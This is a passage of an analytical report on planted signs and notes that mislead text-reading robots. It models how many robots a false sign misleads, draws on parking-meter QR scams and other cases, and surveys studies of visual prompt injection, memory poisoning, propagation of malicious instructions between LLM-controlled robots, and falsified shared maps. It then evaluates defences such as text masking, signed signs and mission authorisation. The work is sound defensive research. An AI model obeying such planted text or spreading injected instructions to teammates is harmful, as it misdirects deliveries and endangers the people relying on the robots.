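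The two sample-carrying robots in Zhejiang suggest a similar figure. Hangzhou Daily reports that each covers 2,700 kilometres a year, or just over seven a day. With an average trip of 300 metres, the pair would make about 50 trips a day. So 40 passes a day seems reasonable for a main corridor between a ward and a laboratory, but too high for most side corridors.

Warehouses can concentrate far more robots in a small area, and robots might pass through a busy aisle hundreds of times a day or more. The operator can count these passes exactly, because its fleet software must track every robot's position. An attacker would have to guess or watch the aisle. The 1,000 passes a day in the table below is also a guess.

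### How many of these robots read

The fleet figures above don't show how many of the robots read text. The director of marketing for dining services at Bowling Green told Axios that its Avride robots use the same technology as the company's robotaxis. A robotaxi has to recognise traffic signs, but this doesn't establish that a delivery robot would read a notice taped to a lamp post or change its route because of one.

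If only one robot in ten reads the sign, the sign has a tenth as many chances each day to mislead one. In the original example, the number of robots misled falls from 17.5 to 8.2, and the sign stays up for 8.2 days instead of 1.75. The number misled falls by only about half because the sign stays up longer when nine robots in ten drive past without revealing it.

The table applies the model to the three settings. Every input is an assumption, including a *p* of 25% for robots that read.

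| Setting | Passes a day | Average wait for routine removal | *d* | Misled if every robot reads | Misled if one in ten reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campus path or pavement | 150 | 14 days | 2% | 46 | 26 |
| Hospital corridor | 40 | 5 days | 5% | 14 | 4 |
| Warehouse aisle | 1,000 | 1 day | 20% | 5 | 4 |

The warehouse has by far the most traffic but the fewest misled robots, because one misled robot in five is assumed to lead to removal there, compared with one in 50 on a pavement. This assumption seems reasonable where one company runs both the robots and the building, because a robot that leaves its route soon gets in the way of others and the people who investigate can also take down the sign. If the warehouse ignored stray robots (*d* = 0), an average of 250 robots would be misled in the same aisle before routine removal.

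The person who deals with a stranded robot on a pavement may work for neither the operator nor the site owner. Coco, for example, has hired a British company, Tyred, to swap batteries, clean and store its robots, and attend emergencies. A Tyred worker collecting a lost robot might notice a strange sign nearby, but their job is to get the robot moving, and as far as they know, the sign could belong to a shop, a council or a building site.

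### False codes on parking machines

Criminals have already planted false objects on a large scale to mislead people. They put QR code stickers on parking machines, and drivers who scan them reach a website that imitates a payment service. Like a robot misled by a planted sign, the driver comes to the place for an ordinary reason and follows an instruction that looks as if it belongs there.

Cities can remove fraudulent stickers quickly once they learn of them. Mississauga, Canada, learned of false QR codes on its parking machines on 22 April 2026. Staff responded within an hour and removed roughly 80 stickers, according to the city's *City warns about fraudulent QR codes on parking machines* (2026). Ottawa learned of a similar fraud on a Monday, and by Friday staff had found and removed stickers from 51 of 616 machines, according to Global News's *Fake QR code stickers being attached to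 Ottawa parking machines, city warns*. Monaco City Hall's *Parking meter fraud in the Principality* (2024) reports the highest share, with stickers on 40 of 86 meters.

These accounts mostly measure time from when the city discovered the fraud, because the cities generally do not know when the criminals put up the first sticker. In Orlando, where the headline of FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando parking meter scam* gives the number of false codes as 200, the authorities had not confirmed how long the fraud had been running. Even when a city responds quickly after discovery, the stickers may already have been up unnoticed for weeks.

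Canterbury City Council published its warning, *QR codes on parking machines "highly likely" to be a scam* (2024), on the day the QR code stickers went up, so a false object can be found in less than a day. But councils only publish notices about stickers they find, so the notices leave out any that nobody has found yet.

Victims' reports served as *d* in at least two places. A driver in Chesterfield alerted the authorities after his bank told him his payment looked suspicious, according to Derbyshire County Council's *Don't be fooled by scam QR codes on parking machines*. In New York, a tourist gave the first warning on Reddit after the website asked for payment in euros, as Gothamist reported in *Parking in NYC is hard enough* (2025).

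A misled robot gets no warning from a bank and does not check whether a sign looks odd. A customer whose lunch is late is the person most likely to notice, and would complain to the delivery app. For *d* to be high, someone at the app or the robot company would have to take the complaint seriously enough to look at where the robot went and what was on the wall there.

The Chesterfield report also led staff to check other machines and clear stickers from several. This kind of sweep can greatly reduce the number of robots misled. Suppose an attacker puts up 80 copies of a sign, each in a place that robots pass 40 times a day. If one report leads staff to remove every copy, the 80 signs together mislead about as many robots as one sign in a very busy place, and the expected total is about 20. If staff remove only the copy that was reported, each of the others keeps misleading robots until it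 is removed separately, and the expected total is about 1,400.

An attacker can plant another object after the first is removed. Leicester City Council's *Fraudsters target council parking machines with fake QR codes* (2024) describes a second wave of stickers soon after staff had found the first. The new stickers had different codes, and there was often more than one on a machine. In the model, the count of misled robots starts again with each new object, although staff who have just dealt with one false sign will probably recognise the next one sooner.

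Routine inspection takes the least effort when somebody already visits the place. In the English borough of Nuneaton and Bedworth, parking officers check the payment machines every time they enter a car park, according to Nuneaton and Bedworth Borough Council. The borough never takes payment by QR code, so an officer can treat any QR code sticker on a machine as false without scanning it. Canterbury, Derbyshire and Mississauga have the same advantage. In Orlando, criminals stuck their codes over legitimate ones, so an inspector had to tell a false code from a real one. An inspector checking a hospital corridor full of genuine notices would have a similar problem.

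### A freeway sign that stayed for eight years

In August 2001, the artist Richard Ankrom added a direction to an official sign above a freeway in central Los Angeles. Drivers often missed the turn for Interstate 5 North, and Ankrom had repeatedly got lost there. The addition matched the state's specifications. According to the Los Angeles Times' *In Artist's Freeway Prank, Form Followed Function*, no one noticed it for nine months, although more than 150,000 motorists passed beneath it every day. That is about 40 million passes in total.

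Officials at Caltrans, the state transport department, learned of the sign from a newspaper column after a friend of Ankrom's leaked the story. They did not plan to remove it immediately because they accepted that it could help drivers. LA Weekly reports that the sign stayed up for a little over eight years, until contractors replaced it during scheduled work.

The directions were correct, so they misled nobody and gave drivers no reason to complain. In the model's terms, *λp* was zero despite the enormous traffic, so the sign could come down only through routine removal. If the directions had been wrong, complaints from lost drivers would probably have exposed the sign much sooner.

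The case is better evidence about *μ*, because even the department responsible for the sign did not recognise it as an addition. Its spokeswoman said experts had assumed it was "an internal job". Frequent inspections help little if inspectors take a planted sign for one of their own, unless they have a list of what should be there.

### Fifty cars a day in a dead end

Automated vehicles can repeat the same odd behaviour many times before anything changes, as Waymo's cars did in 2021, though that episode was not an attack. GBH's *Self-driving Waymo cars gather in a San Francisco neighborhood, confusing residents* (2021) describes cars driving into a dead end on 15th Avenue, turning round and leaving, at all hours. One resident said that up to 50 came on some days. Another said it had been going on for "six, eight weeks, maybe more", according to CBS News' *Self-driving cars keep turning down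 a dead-end San Francisco street*.

If 50 cars had come every day, they would have made between 2,100 and 2,800 visits. The true number must be lower, because 50 came only on the busiest days.

Waymo said the cars turned round because of genuine signs. Government Technology reports that the city had limited traffic on nearby Lake Street under a programme called Slow Streets, so cars heading north on 15th Avenue had to make a U-turn. By this account, each car was obeying the rules, but it was unclear why so many of them took that route.

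Every car also had a human driver on board for emergencies. When residents asked about the turns, the drivers said little more than that the car was following its program. Their presence did not lead anyone to treat the turns as a fault, because nothing went wrong on any single trip. The neighbours noticed because they stayed in one place and saw car after car do the same thing.

A false sign that sent robots on a safe but pointless detour could last for a similar reason. Each robot's record would show a sensible route around a closed corridor. People who work beside the corridor would be best placed to notice, but they may not know whom to tell.

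### Attacks on working robots

None of these cases is a planted-object attack on a working robot. The stickers targeted drivers, Ankrom meant to help, and the Waymo cars were responding to real restrictions. Ling, Burbano and their colleagues recorded successful attacks on robots, but only in experiments.

A lack of public cases would be weak evidence that nobody has tried. If few working robots read signs, most attempts would fail, and the attackers would have no reason to announce them. A successful attempt could also go unrecorded if the operator blames the map and a cleaner throws the sign away before anybody looks for it.

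## What a robot carries away from the place

The false sign in the hospital corridor misled the hypothetical robot by causing it to add the entry "laboratory, west" to its map. If the robot still has that entry tomorrow, it may go the wrong way again without passing the sign. If it shares its map, robots that have never been in that corridor may also go the wrong way. The entry can remain after the sign is gone, but the attacker can't send it new commands, as VOHO's operators could with their malware.

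*Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026), a study of software agents, divides this kind of attack into three steps. The system has to store the false information, retrieve it for a later task, and act on it:

chance of a later mistake = chance of storing × chance of retrieving × chance of acting

If each chance is 50%, passing the place leads to a mistake on a given later task 12.5% of the time. When robots share a memory, one robot can store the entry and another can act on it.

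### From a sticker to a map entry

*Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026) comes closest to testing whether a planted object can corrupt a robot's memory. A robot in a simulated home had to find an object, pick it up and carry it somewhere else. The researchers put a sticker with the object's name on a surface along the robot's route, nearer than the object itself.

The robot kept a three-dimensional map with a label for each small cube of space. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, scored how well each object in view fitted the name of the goal, and the software labelled any object that scored at least 0.28 as the goal. The real goal scored 0.28 to 0.30 and other objects 0.17 to 0.25. A sticker with the right word on it could score as high as the real goal, so a threshold high enough to reject the sticker would also have rejected the goal.

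The robot picked up the wrong thing in 40 of 59 trials, or 68%. In 37 of those 40 it took the sticker, and in the other three it took a knife standing in front of the sticker. All 40 times, it relied on the stored label and did not check again. It sometimes explored for several seconds before coming back.

The sticker was still in view when the robot returned, so the test doesn't show what would have happened if someone had removed it. The map also lasted for only one task. The standard version of this robot doesn't use CLIP and would have been a poor target, so the researchers added CLIP to represent newer designs.

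Iranmanesh and Liu propose three fixes, which they did not test. The robot could store a label only after seeing the object from several angles, treat labels on anything with printed text as unreliable, or check the label again just before grasping the object. The first and third might do little against a sticker that is still there, because the robot would see the same word again. The second addresses the text itself, but a robot that finds rooms by reading signs can't treat all of them as unreliable.

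### Memories that last for days

*ReMEmbR* (2024) describes a memory that covers much longer periods. The robot writes a caption for every three seconds of video and stores it with the time and the robot's position. When somebody later asks where something is, a language model searches the captions and can return a position for the robot to drive to. If a caption copied the words on a false sign, the memory would keep them too. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026), a catalogue of threats, argues that false information could enter a shared memory this way, but it reports no experiment.

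Leaving written words out of captions would keep a false sign's text out of the robot's memory, but room numbers would be lost too. *Industrial ReMEmbR* (Yammine, Wahidi and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version without captions, in which warehouse robots upload compressed representations of their video to a memory shared by the whole fleet. A model on a server describes a scene only when somebody asks about it, perhaps days later. If the compressed version keeps the lettering legible, the model could read a false sign for the first time after someone has taken it down.

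Some designs make old entries hard to remove. *RAVEN* (2026), another navigation memory, mostly treats its stored entries as fixed and leaves updating and pruning to future work. The system in *A Glimpse into Long-term Physical Coexistence with Intelligent Robots* (2026) has more protection, because it uses memories only as context and checks the current scene before acting. That check should catch a stored label for a cup that is no longer there. It would help less with false directions to a laboratory out of sight, because nothing in the corridor contradicts them.

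There is more research on software agents than on robots. *MemoryDojo* (2026) tracks how often behaviour an attacker wanted recurs on later tasks after a single poisoned observation. *Do Agents Dream of False Memories?* (2026) uses altered images, with no added text, to make chat agents misremember a real event or remember an invented one. These attacks use image files in a conversation, so they don't show that a printed pattern in a corridor would work. For robots, Liu and colleagues found only two studies of attacks on context or memory among the 58 attack records they had collected by August 2026.

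*When Memory Lies* (2026) suggests how to fill this gap. Its researchers give a language model notes about an eight-by-eight grid, change which squares are dangerous, and compare how the model navigates with all its notes, with filtered notes and with none. Researchers could run a robot trial the same way, removing a false sign between two tasks.

### When one model plans for several robots

If one model plans for two robots, false text read by one can reach the other without any long-term memory. *When Prompts Control Robots* tested this in a simulated kitchen with two or three robots controlled by GPT-4o-mini. The researchers added a false notice to one robot's list of observations, with an instruction to break a mug and an egg. The test used no printed sign or text recognition, so it shows only what can happen once a robot has read a notice correctly.

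The model received every robot's observations in one prompt and chose an action for each robot. When only the first robot, Alice, had "seen" the notice, the second robot, Bob, carried out at least one of the attacker's actions in all five runs. In a repeat of the test, Bob did so in three of five runs. When only Bob had seen the notice, Alice never carried out any. The table shows the average number of the attacker's actions each robot attempted per run.

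| Who had seen the notice | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Alice only | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Bob only | 0 | 6.6 |
| Both | 2.4 | 7.2 |

The researchers think false text spreads only forwards through the prompt, because the model has already chosen Alice's action when it reaches Bob's observations. This can't be quite right, since a language model receives the whole prompt before it writes any action. In the table, Bob did most of the breaking whichever robot had seen the notice, so the model may instead have given extra jobs to the robot further down the list. The results with three robots fit either explanation. A notice seen by the first robot affected each of the others in three of five runs, while one seen by the last robot affected neither of the others.

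In 13 of 30 attacks on teams, the robots completed both their assigned task and the attacker's goal. Someone who checked only the assigned task, such as whether the food had reached the fridge, would not have noticed these attacks.

The researchers then called the model separately for each robot, including only that robot's observations in each call. Bob carried out none of the attacker's actions in five runs, and neither of Alice's teammates did in five runs with three robots. Alice still obeyed the notice she had seen.

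The robots still shared a list of subtasks and a memory, so the researchers tried 12 more wordings to reach Bob through them. The first seven got the attacker's goals onto the list, but Bob ignored them. The most successful wording entered the shared memory in all five runs and appeared in Bob's stated reasons in four, but it changed his actions in only one. In that run, Bob broke the egg after finishing his own task, which fits the earlier evidence that a robot without a task is easier to mislead. Separate memories would prevent attacks through the shared memory, but the robots would lose useful information about the kitchen.

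### Messages from robot to robot

Robots with separate models can also mislead each other in conversation. In *Propagating Unsafe Actions in LLM Controlled Multi-Robot Collaboration via Single Robot Compromise*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in a simulated warehouse, a hospital and an escort for dangerous cargo. An attacker typed messages to one robot over several rounds until it cooperated and passed malicious instructions to its teammates.

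The researchers recorded 832 unsafe events. The first robot directly triggered 38% of them, and messages forwarded by other robots triggered the other 62%. In 44% of the events, the instructions had travelled at least three steps from robot to robot, and in 10% at least five. The fastest attack compromised the whole team in three rounds on average.

The newest of the five models, GPT-5.1, got full marks in a separate test of resistance to malicious requests. In the warehouse it still scored 0.62 for "infectiousness", on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.69 for the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo. The scale gives extra weight to long chains of messages, so 0.62 is not the share of robots that misbehaved.

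A sign can't build trust over several rounds or try again after a refusal, so this experiment is evidence about what happens after one robot starts sending bad instructions, but it doesn't show that a sign could make a robot start sending them. But a robot misled by a sign would probably pass on false information, such as that a corridor is closed, and its teammates may have less reason to question that than an order to break a rule. Neither study tested a robot honestly reporting a false sign to teammates running separate models.

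### False obstacles in shared maps

A shared map lets robots use each other's observations without exchanging messages about them. *RoboOS-NeXT* (2025), for example, gives a team of robots one memory of places, events and the robots' own condition. *MAPLE-Guard* (2026), which deals with software agents, points out that a false item in shared memory can reach another agent even if the two never communicate directly.

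In *Safe Multi-Robot Collaboration With Uniform Exclusion Using Trust*, Kaminsky, Vékássy and colleagues (2026) corrupted a map shared by three physical robots. Each robot trained a neural network to represent its surroundings, and the robots combined their maps by exchanging these networks. The attacker replaced about 90% of one robot's outgoing messages with a network that contained a false obstacle and hid a real hazard. The team's map became almost identical to the attacker's. When the robots used sensor data to decide which communication links to trust, they rejected every false message.

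*Sybil-Resilient Multi-Drone Exploration of Indoor and Confined Spaces* (Mahesh, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) simulates an attack in which one compromised drone invents up to eight teammates. In the worst case, the invented drones' false reports left an average of 45% of an office unexplored. In the simplest defence, each drone recorded who had reported each part of the map, compared the reports with what it later saw, and deleted everything from a source that was wrong too often. This brought exploration back above 99%.

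Both attacks came through the network. A planted sign would put false information into the map through an honest robot using its normal link, so checking the link would reveal nothing wrong. Comparing reports would expose a wall that isn't there, but not false directions, because the next robot would read the same sign and report the same directions. Reports from ten robots that read the sign are no better evidence of the laboratory's location than a report from one. A person or machine would have to go to the west wing to discover that the laboratory isn't there.

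Good records make it easier to clean up after a false sign is found. *InstAgent* (Luo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) stores the place, the time and the robot's identity with every image in a shared memory. An operator could use such details to find the entries made near the sign, but would also have to trace any plans that other robots had built on those entries.

### Robots that never saw the sign

In the earlier model, a robot had to pass the sign to go wrong, and the count stopped when the sign came down. With a shared memory, neither is true:

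mistakes from memory = daily trips that use the entry × chance of acting on it × days until deletion

In the invented hospital, the sign misled 17.5 robots before somebody removed it. Suppose the whole fleet makes 60 trips a day to the laboratory, every trip retrieves the false entry, and half of them go wrong. If the entry lasts for a week, it causes 210 mistakes, 12 times as many as the sign caused directly. If only one robot has the entry and makes six of those trips a day, the total is 21.

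A single robot can also put the false entry in a shared map. If each misled pass has a one-in-ten chance of storing the entry, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 17 misled passes stores it is 83%. Sharing a map therefore weakens the protection that comes from using several models. A sign that misleads only one model could still affect the others through the map, because any of them can use a plain entry such as "laboratory, west".

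Some false entries could prevent their own correction. In the system that Yammine and colleagues describe, the fleet manager can send later robots around an aisle that the first robot reported as blocked. If somebody clears the aisle but no robot goes back, the map may still show it as blocked. An object with no writing on it could cause this. The classifier for aisle conditions had a balanced accuracy of only 71% in a simulated warehouse, so even without an attacker, an operator would need entries to expire or robots to recheck them.

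Shared memory could make the cause harder or easier to find. When a robot goes astray on another floor, investigators look there and find no sign. If the false entry records where it came from, however, they can trace it to the corridor. Deleting the entry corrects every robot that reads from the shared memory, but they would have to take the sign down first, or the next robot to pass could put the entry back.

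## How robots, fleets and sites can defend themselves

Taking down a false sign and deleting what robots stored from it repairs damage already done, but a defence inside the robot can act before the sign changes any decision. In August 2026, Samarakoon and colleagues tried three such defences on their fruit-sorting task, using the same 20 notes that had misled GPT-4o and Gemini in more than a quarter of trials.

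### Defences inside the robot

The simplest defence was an extra instruction telling the model to ignore any text in the scene and follow only the operator's task. The second used a separate call to the same model, which received the picture, the command and the proposed plan, and corrected any plan that did not follow the command. The third used text-recognition software to find the writing in each picture and cover it with a plain colour before the model received the picture.

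The table gives the notes' success rates as percentages. Each defence went through 1,800 trials per model.

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0 | 29.4 | 5.0 |
| Instruction to ignore text | 6.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Second check | 4.1 | 2.9 | 0 |
| Text masked | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The instruction cut the notes' success by 75% on GPT-4o, 99% on Gemini and 100% on Qwen. The second check cut it by 85%, 90% and 100% respectively, and masking cut it by 100% on all three models.

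These averages include some complete failures. When the command contained the sorting rule, GPT-4o followed two of the notes every time, despite the instruction to ignore them. One was the false calibration notice, and the other told the robot not to use the correct basket. Samarakoon and colleagues connect this with how each model resists notes. Gemini often rejects a note explicitly in its explanations, and the instruction reinforces this. GPT-4o usually doesn't mention the note, so there is less of this behavior to reinforce.

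The second check failed mostly on notes that claimed authority, which were also the most successful notes when there was no defence. This is unsurprising because the checker was the same model and was given the same note. Liu and colleagues warn that a judge of this kind may share the planner's weaknesses. A checker given only the command and the plan would not see the note and would still detect that "blue basket" had become "red basket", but it could not tell whether the plan suited the scene.

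Nobody wrote these 20 notes to get past the defences, and the researchers leave that test to future work. This matters less for the masking result, because the model never receives the words. But masking depends on software finding all the writing, and a printed note lying flat under an overhead camera is about the easiest kind to find.

A 75% cut also protects a fleet less than it seems to. In the earlier hospital example, cutting the success rate per pass by that much would lower the number of misled robots from 17.5 to only about 13. A 99% cut would lower it to between one and two.

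### What a robot loses by ignoring signs

None of the three defences made the models worse at sorting fruit, but that task required no reading. Samarakoon and colleagues point out that the defences could impair a robot that has to identify warehouse shelves, kitchen packaging or medication. A hospital robot with all text masked could not find a room by its number, and a pavement robot that ignored text would miss a roadworks notice.

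Ling and colleagues tested two defences against their own attack, each in a strict and a loose version. The first was an instruction to the model to ignore all text in its surroundings (strict) or only text that was irrelevant to the task or potentially harmful (loose). The second was masking, which covered all writing (strict) or only writing that contained words from a fixed list (loose). Every version reduced the attack's success, and strict masking worked best. The loose versions let more attacks through than the strict ones, partly because the planted text did not need any obviously malicious words.

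The loose versions would be a particularly poor defence against false directions. A sign that reads "Laboratory" beside an arrow is relevant to a robot looking for the laboratory, and it contains no word that a sensible list would ban.

Chang and colleagues tested most directly whether filtering also blocks helpful instructions, although they used an image-editing agent and not a robot. The agent ran on GPT-4o, and the pictures contained either misleading instructions or helpful ones, such as a copyright warning. With a filter that removed embedded instructions, the agent followed none of the misleading ones, but it also followed none of the helpful ones. Without a filter, it had followed 56% of the helpful instructions when they appeared as plain text.

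One proposed defense is for the robot to read everything in view and then decide what to trust. One model call lists the text and symbols in the picture, a second compares them with the user's request and decides which should take priority, and a third writes the plan. With plain text, this cut the success of misleading instructions from 7.8% to 1.1% and raised the success of helpful ones from 56% to 99%.

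Both added steps matter, because when the researchers added only the listing step, misleading instructions succeeded more often on six of the seven models. The largest rises were from 5.5% to 36% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 11.5% to 29% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Making a model read signs more carefully can therefore make it easier to mislead, unless something also checks what the signs are for.

The team also tried the method on a real robot arm. Without the method, GPT-4o moved a toy despite a handwritten warning that the paint was wet, while the system using the method raised an alert. In edited street scenes, the system stopped for a "Road Closed" sign and ignored an advertisement telling drivers to turn right. These were single demonstrations, so they don't give success rates.

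Making three model calls instead of one also makes decisions slower. If each call took two seconds, a robot would make a decision every six seconds instead of every two.

A more basic limit is that the judging step checks whether a sign makes sense in the scene but cannot determine who put it up. A false "corridor closed" notice makes sense in a corridor. If the judge accepts it, this design has the planner follow the sign without seeing the user's request, so one wrong verdict could cancel the delivery.

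### Checking a sign against a list

A robot that knew which signs belonged in a place would not have to judge them by their wording. *bAdvertisement* (2022), a study of printed adverts that mislead driver-assistance systems, proposes a shared database of the locations and contents of traffic signs. With such a database, a robot could look up its position and ignore or report any sign that did not match.

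The proposal relies on other drivers to update the database. If cars add whatever signs their cameras detect, ten cars that pass a false sign will add it to the database, and the sign will match when the eleventh car checks it. The database therefore has to include only signs that somebody has approved.

In a building, the facilities team could keep a list like this, but they would have to update it whenever a department moved or a corridor closed, or robots would start ignoring correct signs. A complete list of direction signs would also contain most of the information needed for a map, so a hospital willing to maintain the list might do better to give its robots a map with the laboratory on it and let them use signs only to confirm where they are.

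A list is more useful for temporary changes, when the map is out of date. If the facilities team enters a diversion on the list when it puts up the notice, the robot can check the notice against the list.

### Signs that prove who issued them

*bAdvertisement* also suggests putting a QR code on every genuine traffic sign and having vehicles ignore signs without one. An ordinary code would not be enough, because anybody can photograph it and print a copy.

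A digital signature would make copying much less useful. The site owner writes a short message *m* containing the sign's text, the direction of its arrow, its position and an expiry date. A secret key turns *m* into a signature *s*, which the owner prints on the sign with *m* as a code. Robots carry the matching public key, which can check signatures but cannot create them. A robot then accepts the sign only if

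Verify(public key, *m*, *s*) = 1

and the text, arrow and position in *m* match what the robot sees and where it is. If somebody copies a genuine sign to another corridor, the signature is still valid but the position is wrong.

A valid signature shows that the owner approved the message, but not that the message is true. For example, the laboratory may have moved since the owner signed it. A signature also doesn't prevent somebody from covering a genuine sign, which would leave the robot without directions but wouldn't mislead it.

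Burbano and colleagues object that authentication requires a closed, well-defined group of trusted people. A household might teach a device to accept commands from its members, but a public street or a disaster zone has no such group. They give the example of a self-driving car, which has to respond to road workers directing traffic with hand-held signs even though it has never encountered those workers before.

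This objection has little force in a warehouse, where one company usually controls the building, the robots and the official signs. That company can issue all the signed codes and require contractors to request temporary ones. The main exception is text on boxes from other companies. A robot has to read those labels, but it can treat them as information about the box and never as directions.

Signing is harder in a hospital. It has one owner, but ward staff, infection-control teams and builders all put up notices, sometimes at night. The hospital could easily sign its permanent direction signs and planned diversions, but it could not expect a nurse to obtain a signature before warning people about a wet floor. Robots would therefore need to heed some unsigned warnings but follow only signed directions.

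The objection is largely right on a pavement. A council could digitally sign its own street signs and share a list of planned roadworks, but neither would cover a burst pipe or a police cordon. Shops, utilities and event organisers also have good reasons to put up signs. A robot that works in several cities would need each city's keys. Even a well-run scheme would leave many genuine signs unsigned, so the robot needs a rule for what unsigned signs can make it do.

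### Letting signs inform but not command

Liu and colleagues suggest in their survey that text in the surroundings may help a robot understand the scene, but should not override a goal set by an authenticated user. Chepuri and Srivastava (2026) built a program that enforces this rule and describe it in *AuthGuard-R*.

In one example, a hospital robot is taking medicine to Nurse Station 101 when its camera picks up a printed notice that the station is closed and all packages should go to Station 103. The robot can reach Station 103 without hitting anything or exceeding a speed limit, so a program that checks only physical safety would allow the trip.

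In their design, the operator signs the mission before the robot leaves. The signed record names the robot, the package and the destination, along with the areas it may enter, the tools it may use and the time by which it must finish. The language model can propose any action it likes. A small conventional program then compares the proposal with the record, one condition at a time:

authorised = *C*₁ and *C*₂ and … and *C*ₘ

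Each *C* is one condition, such as the right package or a permitted area. The robot carries out the action only if every condition is met and a separate program finds the action physically safe.

The program also tracks where each piece of information came from. The planner can use text from the camera to determine that a door is closed, but not to replace the destination. If Station 101 really has closed, the operator signs a new mission.

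To test this, Chepuri and Srivastava gave two models a mission and false information from an untrusted source, such as camera text or a printed note. Claude Haiku 4.5 proposed an unauthorised action in 23 of 120 trials, and the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B did so in 86 of 120. The program rejected all 109 of these actions. In a separate test, the safety check alone allowed all 11 actions that were unauthorised but physically safe. The two checks together blocked all 11 and allowed all seven legitimate actions.

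The program's perfect score partly reflects how the researchers measured it. They counted a model as misled only when it changed something the mission had fixed, and the program checks for exactly those changes. It can miss harmful changes to anything the mission leaves unspecified. In one early trial, it let a robot return to base because nobody had specified that the robot should do so only when its battery was low. The researchers have not yet tested the system in a full robot simulator.

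False directions are harder to defend against because they don't change the robot's destination. The hypothetical hospital robot that turned west was still trying to reach the laboratory. The program would have stopped it only if the mission had listed the permitted corridors and left out the west wing, and a robot without a complete map may not have such a list. A deadline would at least limit the detour. If the mission allowed ten minutes, the robot would have to stop and ask for help after that.

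A site could also let unsigned signs make a robot slow down, stop or ask for help, but never send it somewhere new. The robot would still obey a wet-floor notice or a police cordon. An attacker could still cause delays, but if each stopped robot sends a picture to a person, that person may spot the planted sign after the first or second delay. Sending pictures would greatly raise *d*, the chance in the earlier count that one misled robot leads to the sign's removal.

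However, somebody has to answer these requests, and the robots wait in the meantime. If 40 robots a day stop for three minutes each, the fleet loses two hours. Liu and colleagues recommend that tests of defences report false stops and delays as well as blocked attacks, since a robot that always refuses to move is secure but does no work.

Only five of the 61 defence records in the survey deal with signs and other meaningful objects in the surroundings, while 46 protect the point where a model's decision becomes an action. Many of the defences in the larger group look for dangerous movements, so they could easily miss a robot that moves safely but goes to the wrong room.

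### Three reports or nine

When these defences fail, each operator may see only one odd event, even if robots from several companies have been misled at the same place.

Suppose that every misled robot produces a report, and that a reporting desk orders a search after three reports from one place. If all the operators use the same desk, the third misled robot triggers the search. If four operators keep their reports to themselves and each waits for three, up to eight robots can be misled before the ninth triggers a search.

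With *k* operators and a threshold of *m* reports, the largest number of misled robots needed is

*k*(*m* − 1) + 1

Without pooling, at most nine robots are misled before a search. If each misled robot is equally likely to belong to any of the four operators, the average is 5.9, and the number reaches nine only about 4% of the time. Pooling therefore roughly halves the average.

The saving grows if most mistakes go unreported. If only one misled robot in ten leads to a report, an average of 30 robots are misled with pooling and 59 without. At ten misled robots a day, the difference is about three days.

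Pooling reports helps most against signs that work on every company's robots. If a sign misled only one company's model, pooling would not speed up the search, because all the reports would come from that company anyway.

### False alarms

A shared desk also receives more reports that have nothing to do with planted signs. Suppose 40 robots a day pass a place and one pass in 200 leads to a report for an ordinary reason, such as a mapping fault. The desk would receive an average of 1.4 such reports a week. If they arrive independently, it would receive three or more in about 17% of weeks and order a needless search each time. If four operators split the traffic equally and kept separate desks, at least one of them would order a needless search in about 2% of weeks.

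A needless search might take a hospital porter five minutes, but on a pavement it might mean sending somebody across the city. The desk could reduce false alarms by counting only reports of the same mistake, such as several robots turning left at the same door. It could also ask for pictures before sending anybody. If the robots photographed the same unfamiliar notice shortly before going wrong, two reports might be enough.

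The desk should not close a route based on reports alone, because someone could disrupt deliveries by making up reports. It should also be careful with any AI model that reads the reports, because a transcript of a planted sign contains the same instruction that misled the robots.

### What carmakers already share

European carmakers already pool warnings about dangerous roads. The European Road Safety Charter's *Data for Road Safety* describes a partnership in which road authorities, vehicle manufacturers and service providers share data reciprocally. According to a timeline from ERTICO, the transport organisation that hosts the partnership, work began in 2017 and the members signed an agreement in October 2020. The European Road Safety Charter's *DFRS and Euro NCAP join forces for safer roads in Europe* adds that the members exchange data through a decentralised system, with a contract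 among them.

Competing carmakers can share hazard warnings on a large scale. Tires & Parts' *Ford Shares Connected Car Data with Other Manufacturers* reports that in a 16-month trial, partners including Ford, BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Volvo exchanged tens of millions of messages about hazards such as slippery roads and broken-down vehicles.

Intertraffic's *connected vehicle safety* describes a scheme whose members share data on eight types of hazard defined in EU regulation, including slippery roads, people or animals on the road, and obstacles or debris. None of the eight is a false sign, so the scheme would need a new category to cover planted signs. An operator could report a planted box as an obstacle, but not a notice taped to a wall, because it doesn't obstruct anything.

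Crash reporting has a similar gap. In 2021, the US road-safety regulator began requiring companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles, but that requirement doesn't cover a delivery robot that goes to the wrong entrance without crashing.

### Privacy and commercial reluctance

Ford's cars process signals such as emergency braking or fog light use on board to identify hazards, and the company shares anonymised warnings. Robot operators could do the same. A report needs the place, the time, the robot's wrong decision and a picture of the sign. Cropping the picture to the sign would remove most of the personal information, such as patients standing nearby, and still show the lettering and the tape.

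Commercial reluctance may be harder to overcome. Reporting a slippery road does not reflect badly on Ford, but competitors can learn about a robot's weakness, and perhaps about its routes and customers, from a report that a sign misled it. Operators might be more willing to report a suspicious sign without saying whether any of their robots obeyed it. The desk could start a search from such a report, but it would not know how much harm the sign was doing.

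Cryptography could help companies share evidence while keeping their software private. *Hermes Seal* (2026) describes a vehicle that broadcasts a stop sign's location and proves that it is keeping a safe distance from the sign. In another example, a vehicle proves how accurate its perception system is without revealing the system's outputs. Such proofs could make reports from competitors easier to trust, but they would not show that the sign was genuine.

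A site owner, such as a hospital or city, could also let robots in only if their operators agree to report suspicious signs to one desk. In return, the owner would promise to investigate the signs.

### Inspection at the site

Whatever the robots do, somebody still has to find the object and take it down. To help staff recognise an unofficial notice, a hospital could number and date every direction sign, keep a list of the numbers, and tell cleaners and porters to report any sign without a number. A forger could copy the format, but would also need a number that matched the list.

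In the earlier hospital example, a passing cleaner had a one-in-14 chance each day of recognising the false sign. If numbering raised that chance to one in two, the expected number of misled robots would fall from 17.5 to 10. If nobody ever connected the robots' mistakes with the sign, the drop would be larger, from 140 to 20.

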